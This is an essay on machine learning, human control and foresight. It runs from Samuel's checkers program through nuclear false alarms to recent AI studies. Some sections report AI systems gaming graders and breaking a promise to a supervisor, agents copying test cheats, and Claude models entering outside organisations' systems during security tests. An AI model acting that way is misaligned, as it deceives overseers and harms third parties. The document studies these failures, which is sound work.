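In Wiener's account of the learning, the machine stops playing from time to time to work out which weights best fit the games it has won. Samuel's program instead changed its weights during play, about twenty times in an average game.

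The two men also gave different figures for how long the program took to overtake its author. Samuel wrote of 8 or 10 hours of playing time, and Wiener of 10 to 20 hours of "working and indoctrination". Wiener may have been counting more than play, but he did not say where he got his figure. Samuel's is the better one to use, since he ran the experiments.

Alpha learned erratically at first. In 28 games of self-play it won 16 and lost 12, and at least twenty different features held the heaviest weight at some point. Some fairly good amateurs who played it called it tricky but beatable. After Samuel made the adjustments more cautious, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, drew six and lost four. It still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner, which human players manage easily enough.

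### A move that nobody planned

A simplified program with two features shows how learning can produce a move the programmer did not foresee. The first feature is the *back row*. A player who keeps men there stops the opponent from reaching it and getting a king. The feature is 1 if only the machine guards its back row, −1 if only the opponent does, and 0 if both or neither do. The second feature is *mobility*, the number of squares the machine can move to minus the number open to the opponent. Following the usual advice to guard the back row, the programmer starts with a weight of 8 for the back row and 1 for mobility.

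During self-play, Alpha reaches a position in which only its opponent has a guarded back row, but Alpha has two more squares to move to. With a weight of 8 on the back row and 1 on mobility, the score is 8 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −6. On its next turn, Alpha looks ahead and finds a higher score, so it subtracts one from the back-row weight and adds one to the mobility weight. After three such changes, the back-row weight is 5 and the mobility weight is 4.

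The program now plays a person and has to choose between two moves:

| Move | Back row | Mobility | Score with weights 8 and 1 | Score with weights 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the guard at home | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Advance the guard | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The program advances the guard. The programmer wrote every rule that led to this move, but with the weights he chose, the program would have kept the guard at home. To foresee the change, he would have had to know which positions would come up in self-play, and these depended on weights that changed as the games went on. In practice, he could find out only by running the program.

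The lesson Alpha learned may also be wrong. Perhaps the open back row did no harm in those three games because Beta failed to attack it. Samuel found that bad play by an opponent often fooled his program, and he reduced the corrections it made when a position turned out better than expected.

Samuel's records from the first 28 games also count against his talk of subsidiary intentions. Two features that had once had the heaviest weights later returned to the top of the list with the opposite sign, so the program first played toward positions with these features and later avoided them. If Samuel intended both, he intended opposite things. It is more natural to say that he intended the learning procedure and discovered afterwards what it had produced.

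### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, a checkers player from Stamford, Connecticut. On its 25th move it weakened its own back row. Samuel annotated the move as "le coup de maître", the master stroke, and declared the win certain. In an analysis reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the development of a much stronger program called Chinook, calls it a terrible blunder that gave Nealey a chance to draw, which he missed.

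Others exaggerated the victory. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. In the obituary *Arthur Samuel*, McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990) described Nealey as the reigning state champion and ranked him fourth in the country. The University of Texas at Austin course page *Samuel's Checkers Program* describes the 1959 program as playing "at championship level". In fact, Nealey first won the state title in 1966, and his reputation came mainly from beating local players. He also won the rematch, played by mail, with one win and five draws.

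In 1966 Samuel's checkers program played four games against each of the two men contesting the world championship and lost all eight. The next year, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel (1967) wrote that his improved program still could not outplay masters. In an unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he added that even weaker players had found ways to lead it into positions it played very badly, and he attributed its learning mostly to "brute speed". Some people nevertheless continued to believe that he had solved checkers. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official why the agency had rejected his checkers research, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

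Wiener's argument does not depend on the legend, since it requires only that the program could outplay Samuel for a while.

### Counting the squares on the board

The program's moves often surprised Samuel, but he approved of the result, since he had wanted a program that learned to play well and he got one. He had to take some care to get it because of a problem he mentions in a footnote.

Alpha's learning rule was meant to make each score agree with the scores that came later. A program could satisfy this rule perfectly and still play terribly, by scoring each position on something that never changes. Samuel's example was the number of squares on the checkerboard. He prevented this by including a term for the number of pieces and not letting the program alter it. He also had to give the term the right sign, because with the sign reversed, the program would have chosen moves that lost its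 pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them.

This is a small example of Wiener's literal-goal argument, and Samuel had dealt with the problem before Wiener's paper appeared. He could do so because he knew exactly what he wanted, like the householder setting a thermostat.

### Training for high marks

Sutton and Barto treat Samuel's method as a forerunner of modern *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts itself to get higher scores. AI companies use reinforcement learning to train large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks as "agents". An automatic *grader* scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well.

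For these systems, "what it is told" now has a second meaning. The computer still executes its program exactly, including the arithmetic on the learned weights, but a user's order in English is part of the data that the program processes. A model can therefore fail to follow a plain order even though the computer executes every instruction correctly. In 1960 the orders people gave a computer were its program, so Samuel had no reason to separate the two meanings.

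The makers of such a model want it to learn what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the makers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish them. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy read, for example, that OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that the company's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy writes code with the quotation marks it read that the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the leadership's.

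They first tried this on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please in most cases, but it did less well with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They added European Union law as a fourth authority, paired the four in every possible way, and used three matters of coding style, which required 36 retrained copies of each version. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other.

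Højmark and colleagues also tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
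|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading the documents, the late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. Documents about a leadership that demands honesty hardly changed that rate, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. So the late version behaved honestly mainly when honesty earned marks. Approval failed here in a way that Samuel's account does not allow for, because the model followed the marking scheme against the stated wishes of the people who ran the company.

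The researchers tested unfinished versions, and safety training might have changed the behaviour. The trend was strong on two of their four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. They make no claim about uses outside the tasks they tried, such as conversation. Still, OpenAI got a model that breaks promises for marks without anyone there having to want one.

### Cheating that spreads

Even when makers have tested a model, they may not be able to foresee what many copies of it will do together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests, but an agent could write "ABORT" and explain the fault. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents, each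 a separate session with one of six leading models.

Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Among those who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

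A defender of Samuel might say that these agents had received two conflicting instructions, and the evidence partly supports this. A single sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat while working alone, and many agents cited the earlier acceptance as a reason for copying. But the agents could still see the explicit rule, and whoever wrote it would have expected them to give it more weight than an automatic label.

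Not every model in the study behaved this way. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. The difference between 7 and 94 per cent bears most on foresight, because a company that tested these agents one at a time would have concluded that they rarely cheat and would have been badly wrong about how they behave in a team.

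### Real systems entered by mistake

Both studies took place under controlled conditions, but a failure at Anthropic affected outsiders. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations during security tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had given them one. At first Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for part of an exercise.

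In September Anthropic published a harsher assessment, which also covered a fourth incident. It now faulted the models' own behaviour. The models had interpreted evidence about their surroundings in whatever way let them continue, and they had pursued their task recklessly. For the most serious case, researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unmistakable.

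The people who set up the tests had told the models something false, so one could blame the input, as Samuel might have done. That explains how each incident began, but the models later had good evidence that the statement was wrong. Anthropic had not foreseen the problem either, since its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

In its assessment, Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did, which fits Samuel's view that a machine has no will of its own. But the models still harmed other organisations while pursuing a task that people had set them, the kind of failure Wiener had warned about. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to attack anything. In the company's simulation of the worst incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions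 in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for the model involved in the actual incident.

### Blame and control

A present-day follower of Samuel could accept all these results and still defend much of his position. People chose the models' training data, the objective that training rewarded and where the models were used. OpenAI chose to have a grader mark o3's attempts. Vaid decided which code would count as accepted in the record. Anthropic and its testing partner left open a connection they believed was closed, and Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened if they had isolated the tests properly. The honest results from Claude Opus 5.5 also suggest that different choices lead to different behaviour. On this view, a machine's conduct can always be traced to human decisions, so people remain responsible for it.

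This is right as an account of blame, and it matters in practice because it stops a company from excusing itself by saying that its model made the decision. Wiener would have agreed, since he feared that officials would use machines to escape responsibility. The defence no longer needs the doubtful idea that people intend whatever their machines do, because people can be responsible for harm they never intended if they took a risk they should have avoided.

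But people can be responsible for something they do not control. If a dam bursts because of a bad design, the engineer is to blame for the flood, even though he has no control over the water. Investigators can trace the harm back to the decisions behind it after it has happened, and take months if necessary. To control a machine, people must know what their decisions will lead to before they release it.

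After the incidents, Anthropic searched its training for the source of the models' biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. It did find some evidence that additional alignment training reduces the problem. The company accepts that its models' behaviour was a failure of its own work, but it cannot say exactly which of its decisions caused it. Makers in that position must either keep a machine away from anything it could damage or rely on noticing and stopping trouble after the machine has started.

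## Can people intervene in time?

Since the first missile-warning radars went into service in 1960, military commanders have relied on people to catch the warning system's mistakes. The system has several times reported a nuclear attack that was not happening, and each time officers caught the mistake before it led to a launch. That record is the best evidence for the military's assurance that people would remain in command. Wiener's time-scale argument is a reason to doubt that the record will last, because officers needed time to discover each mistake, and faster weapons reduce that time.

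To stop a machine, people need authority, information and time. They have authority if the rules and the wiring let them overrule it. They have information if they can learn that the machine is wrong, preferably from something other than the machine. They have time if they can learn this and act on it before the harm becomes irreversible. The military promised that people would have authority. Wiener did not dispute this, but his examples involve the other two requirements. His patient with ataxia lacks information, and his sorcerer's apprentice runs out of time.

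### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and its computer reported a missile attack. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. The computer matched the echo to one of these later pulses, so it placed the object only a few thousand miles away. The computer scientist Alan Borning observes in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act.

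Accounts of the alarm differ. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Borning and Wright, 2015) describes NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, receiving a warning of a massive attack with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. A newspaper article from the early 1960s, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, mentions a signal that a single missile was on its way. Either way, officers had good reason to doubt the alarm, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York.

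They were right to doubt the figure of 99.9 per cent, whatever it measured. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the system will give roughly 100 false alarms and one real one in 100,000 days, so an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a severe crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 100, an alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. It can therefore be a mistake to doubt an alarm in a crisis, even if the same doubt would be reasonable in quiet times.

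The officers of 1960 also had time. According to the newspaper article about a later false alarm, positive control would have given the country's leaders at least two hours to check the warning before they had to send the bombers a final order.

### Simulated missiles on the live screens

By 1979 satellites could detect the heat of a missile's engine within seconds of launch, and radars could confirm its path minutes later. Officers discussed doubtful signals by telephone. Duty officers held a *missile display conference*, and called in more senior commanders for a *threat assessment conference* if the threat seemed possible. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give these details in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They counted 147 display conferences in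 eighteen months, about two a week, on signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference.

One of the four came on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, joined the call at four in the morning. He wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) that the radar had shown the launch with high confidence. Technically, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have started a conference that included the Secretary of Defense, but he and his colleagues considered it and did not do so at once. Their hesitation was sensible, but the rules had not provided for it.

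The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the screens showed the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. NORAD had been testing software on its working computers, and data simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live warning display. Newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), how the data got there remained unexplained, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

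The alert lasted about six minutes. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, recounted what he had heard about the episode from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A telephone call woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of about 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, he heard that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed no launches.

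NORAD's officers maintained that they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false. Both accounts could be true. The satellites and radars showed no attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also reports, and the officers could see this for themselves. Brzezinski was closer to the person with authority to launch, but he knew only what he heard by telephone.

### A chip worth 46 cents

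NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages formatted like real attack warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, and more eighteen seconds later. The duty controller sent about a hundred B-52 crews to start their engines. The screens cleared and then showed an attack by land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed something else.

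Hart and Goldwater found that officers had three reasons to disbelieve the alert: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Borning writes that the officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. The whole incident took about thirty minutes, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to Carter. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference procedure was still running.

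NORAD's staff had no display of what their equipment was sending to the others. They added one afterwards and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning. Engineers also quickly installed a program to recognise the error if it came back. When it did, on 6 June, the program failed to identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributes the system's wider shortcomings to poor management and unsuitable computers.

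Hart and Goldwater concluded that although the country depended on computers, "we are not controlled by them". They had good grounds, since launching missiles would have taken many more steps, each controlled by senior people. But a GAO official later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and worried that the same officers might not have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

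### Petrov's five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the screen showed an American missile launch, and then four more. The satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as the glare of missile engines. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm before radar could have confirmed this, though he later said he had not been certain. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system.

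Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars. Still, his report kept a false warning from reaching more powerful people who knew less about the satellites. He was an engineer by training and thought that a colleague with a purely military background might have passed on what the screen showed.

Extra time helps only if people can use it to learn something. On 1 September, earlier in that tense month, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. The airliner had first entered Soviet airspace more than two hours before, so Soviet air defence had far longer than Petrov to find out what was happening.

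### How far the record can be trusted

Officers caught all five of these alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 signals, and officers dismissed nearly all of them without involving anyone senior. A critic who had read only Wiener would have expected a worse record. But five successes are too few to establish that serious failures are rare. If officers had a one-in-four chance of being fooled by each alarm, they would still have about a 24 per cent chance of catching all five.

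The officers also had help they could not count on having again. In 1960 the bombers could turn back. The missile counts in the 1980 alarm looked absurd, as did the five missiles reported to Petrov. The alarm of November 1979 was realistic, so the officers had to rely on the satellites and radars to show that it was false.

None of the American alarms came during a confrontation in which people already expected war. Borning argues that officers in that situation would be slower to blame the computer. His example is from 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received four alarming reports at once: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that together they might set off NATO's war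 plan, which called for a single massive nuclear strike. The jets were actually a flock of swans, and the other three reports were also wrong or had innocent explanations.

Each side's precautions could also alarm the other. The Soviet Union may have been able to observe some of the American preparations on 3 June 1980. It could have responded by readying its own forces, which the Americans would then have seen. When reporters asked an assistant secretary of defense about this danger, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question." Pentagon officials detected no Soviet response.

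### Firing before the warheads land

A country that adopts *launch on warning* fires its missiles on sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has landed. American planners considered this policy because missiles in silos are fixed targets, and Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy them. An attacker gains little by hitting an empty silo, so Soviet leaders would have less reason to attack if they believed the silos might be empty by the time their warheads arrived.

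Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that officials were divided over whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, who would later warn about shrinking response times, told President Eisenhower that better sensors could give the country time to fire its missiles before the enemy destroyed them. Analysts for the National Security Council replied the next year that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be called back. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to survive an attack.

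The question came up again in the dispute over Safeguard. Some leading opponents of missile defence, apparently including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested launch on warning as another way to protect the Minuteman force. This would have replaced a defence that computers would largely control with a policy under which false warnings had even worse consequences. A White House adviser called the idea "dangerous and irresponsible" and noted that half of the initial reports from one type of warning radar were false. But he acknowledged the idea's appeal, since the new satellites might produce only one false alarm a year.

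Paul Nitze, a veteran of nuclear policy, thought that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Harold Brown, a physicist, wanted the ability to do it as a deterrent, but not necessarily a policy of using it. As Carter's Secretary of Defense, he supported adding such an option to the nuclear war plan, and planners included it from 1 October 1979. Officials preferred to call it "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the same way as launch on warning. That autumn, Odom advised dropping the option because the warning system was "just not good enough". The simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens a few weeks later.

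The physicist Richard Garwin worked out a more careful version, in which the United States would fire only about fifty missiles, unarmed, and arm them in flight by a coded command. Planners would settle the response in advance, and the president would confirm that a massive attack was under way. Garwin calculated that the risk of random signals imitating the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

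Borning accepts the arithmetic but thinks it is misleading because it covers only one way the system could fail. Under Garwin's plan, the warning would come from satellites alone, without waiting for radar. Soviet officers would also see fifty missiles approaching, with no way of knowing they were unarmed. Borning is right on both points. A reliable code ensures the launch order comes from the president, but it cannot show whether the president had good reason to give it.

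Herbert York objected that only a "preprogrammed President" could take part in a decision to launch on warning. The phrase appears in *'Launch On Warning'* (Schaefer, 1981), an activist's attack on the policy. Schaefer says the policy leaves the decision entirely to machines, but most of the proposals she describes kept a yes-or-no choice for the president. York's phrase is more accurate, because the president would have full authority but would rely on reasoning that other people had done years earlier.

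### A budget of thirty minutes

An intercontinental missile's flight lasts about half an hour, and a president could think only in the time left after detection, assessment, briefing and launch. A missile from a submarine near the coast takes about fifteen minutes. Borning writes that satellite data are ready within minutes of a launch, while the warning radars detect a missile about halfway through its flight. Analysts at RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The table combines these figures with assumed times of two minutes for the satellite report, two for assessing the warning, and three for reaching and briefing the president.

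| Minutes | Intercontinental attack, waiting for radar | Intercontinental attack, satellites only | Submarine attack, satellites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight of the incoming missiles | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Until the sensors report | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Assessing the warning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reaching and briefing the president | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| From decision until the missiles are clear | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Left for the decision** | **3** | **16** | **1** |

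Waiting for radar takes thirteen minutes. But an independent kind of sensor exposed the false alarm of November 1979, so the president can hardly have both a well-checked warning and time to consider it. In Wiener's terms, the minutes spent noticing and understanding come out of the same fixed total.

Published estimates of how long a president would have to decide on a launch vary with their assumptions. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives two or three minutes at best. Bruce Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gives six minutes or less in some situations, after a briefing that may last only thirty seconds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes a figure of twelve minutes at most. The time left for a decision also depends heavily on how long launch crews need. A contractor's study in the 1970s allowed fifteen minutes for decoding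 the order and carrying it out, which was more than would have remained after a radar check. Blair, who had served on a launch crew, said it took three minutes at most. The National Park Service, which preserves a Minuteman control centre, puts the crew's work at under five minutes.

A submarine attack on the command system left even less time to respond. A 1981 Pentagon report found that only three and a half minutes might pass between the first missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command posts and communications. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time.

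The deadline applies only to launching, however. A president can always refuse, and American submarines could still retaliate long afterwards. Critics inside the Pentagon wrote in 1978 that the president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". In practice, everyone in the chain of command follows a checklist, expects an order to retaliate and presses the president for it before the silos are hit. Blair calls this "jamming" the president. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, as saying that in practice the system pushed the president "invariably" towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

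In the defence act for fiscal year 2019, Congress requested a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. Chambers, Warden and colleagues reported the results in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. Blair proposed eliminating the silo-based missiles, because submarines can wait months for an order. This would add more time than any faster computer could, but it means giving up weapons that the Air Force values.

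### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had even more reason to fear a surprise attack, because more of their weapons were in silos. The American Pershing II missiles that NATO began deploying in Europe in 1983 could reach Soviet territory in twelve minutes or less. Soviet engineers developed a system called Perimeter so that the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders.

The National Security Archive, drawing on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes Perimeter as semi-automatic. Under specified conditions, such as a loss of contact with the political and military leadership and signs of nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets. As these rockets flew, they would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. On this account, Perimeter was not Kahn's Doomsday Machine, because people still had to act before anything was fired.

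Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether engineers also built a version of the system that needed no officers, or only proposed one that the leadership rejected. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how free the officers were to refuse, or how the system has changed since the early 1990s. Blair was uneasy that it gave launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

A serious argument for such a system is that a leader who is sure his country will retaliate even if he is dead has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. Perimeter may therefore have reduced the pressure to launch early, but it did so by moving the decision to officers who would be worse placed than anyone to detect a mistake. They would have authority, and perhaps even time, but almost no independent information, because they would be cut off from their superiors and the signals in front of them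 would all point towards launching.

### The ironies of automation

All these arrangements rely on someone who watches an automatic system and steps in when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that person is badly placed to do so. She was writing mainly about operators of chemical plants and other industrial processes. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over in an emergency.

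Skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost much of his skill by the time he has to take control. He will also need more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong. He will understand the process less well too, since people learn how a system behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her day drew on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

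Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An operator who has to take over also needs to know what the process has been doing, so staff in some plants came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. A president woken at night would have only the few minutes left by the time budget to understand an attack.

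NORAD's officers were good at recognising false alarms partly because they had so many. Two doubtful signals a week kept them in practice and gave them reason to be sceptical. If better satellites cut the number to one a year, each alarm would be more believable and the officers judging it would have less experience. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems might require the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely need to step in and so get little practice.

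Simulated attacks are the obvious way to train people to intervene, but simulated data can cause a false alarm, as it did at NORAD in 1979. Simulations also prepare people only for failures that somebody has imagined. Hart and Goldwater doubted that planners could write a checklist for every situation, and asked whether training gave officers the right balance between following the checklist and using their judgement.

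### Human control today

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law that December, made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. These commitments concern who has authority over nuclear weapons. They would rule out a Doomsday Machine, and having two nuclear powers on record against such a machine is useful.

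Both texts do much less to protect information and time. A president could make the decision personally, as they require, based on a warning that AI had assembled and nobody had time to check. Borning anticipated this in 1987, when defence companies were already promoting fully automatic methods of merging data from many sensors into a single picture. Merging the data saves minutes, but it could hide the kind of disagreement between displays that helped officers recognise the false alarm in June 1980.

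Rules for other weapons leave a similar gap. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and "appropriate" has the same weakness as "realistic" in Johnson and Kobler's 1962 rule. An officer who has four seconds to approve each target exercises some judgement, but probably not enough to catch a mistake.

Commanders still have to choose between certainty and speed. The Nautilus Institute (2026) has analysed a partly censored US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning. For regional forces, the instruction sets out a doctrine of "assured" warning, which accepts that some warnings may be false to gain more time to alert people. This is reasonable if the warning only sends troops to shelter, but it would be very dangerous as a basis for launching weapons that cannot be recalled.

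AI companies, too, promise that people can step in if their models misbehave, and they seldom face a deadline of minutes. Their main problem is lack of information, because a model may do more work in an hour than its supervisors can read in a week. During the test incidents of 2026, Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems before anyone stopped them. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and only secondarily because of the company's safeguards. Examples that the public version leaves out led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If so, people's safety depends for now more on the models' limits than on anyone's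 ability to intervene, and it will decline as the models improve.

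## How capable would machines become, and how soon?

METR concluded that people are safe from Anthropic's models mainly because of what the models cannot yet do. People who rely on a machine's limits for safety need some idea of how long those limits will last. Engineers and scientists of the 1950s and 1960s made many forecasts of when machines would overcome their limits, and nearly all the predicted dates have now passed.

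### Forecasts with dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon made four ten-year forecasts, one of them about chess. He also expected computers to discover an important new mathematical theorem and to write music of real aesthetic value, and he expected most theories in psychology to become computer programs or statements about programs.

Burck collected more forecasts in 1964. Marvin Minsky thought that computers would be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years, and that they might hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or five if researchers worked hard, or never if they loafed. Arthur Samuel expected that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss tasks with computers almost as they did with other employees. That year Wiener reported in *God and Golem, Inc.* that his chess-playing friends expected machines to reach master class in ten to twenty-five years.

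Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, quotes Good's 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, to within a factor of 1.5. In 1962 Good predicted 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, sixteen years later than he had predicted in 1962.

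| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon | 1957 | A computer discovers an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; a program settled an open question in algebra in 1996 |
| Simon | 1957 | A computer writes music of aesthetic value | 1967 | Missed; critics still disagree about later attempts |
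| Simon | 1957 | Most psychological theories take the form of programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Good | 1959 | A useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1964 | Computers are in many ways smarter than people | 1994 | Too vague to mark |
| Minsky | 1964 | A computer holds a reasonable conversation | 1974 | Missed by nearly fifty years |
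| Samuel | 1964 | Businessmen discuss their work with computers | About 1984 | Missed by about forty years |
| Wiener's friends | 1964 | Chess machines reach master class | 1974–1989 | Came true in 1983 |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed; none exists in December 2026 |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Minsky, according to *Life* | 1970 | A machine has average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed; Minsky denied saying it |

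The clearly successful forecast came from Wiener's friends, who had predicted a less capable machine than Simon did and allowed more time for it. Belle, a chess computer from Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating in 1983. Minsky's thirty-year forecast was almost certain to come true, because computers already outdid people at arithmetic when he made it.

Samuel's predicted date for conversing with machines was forty years too early, but he described the result well. Office workers now discuss tasks with language models, and most of them connect to a distant central machine, as he expected smaller companies to do by video telephone.

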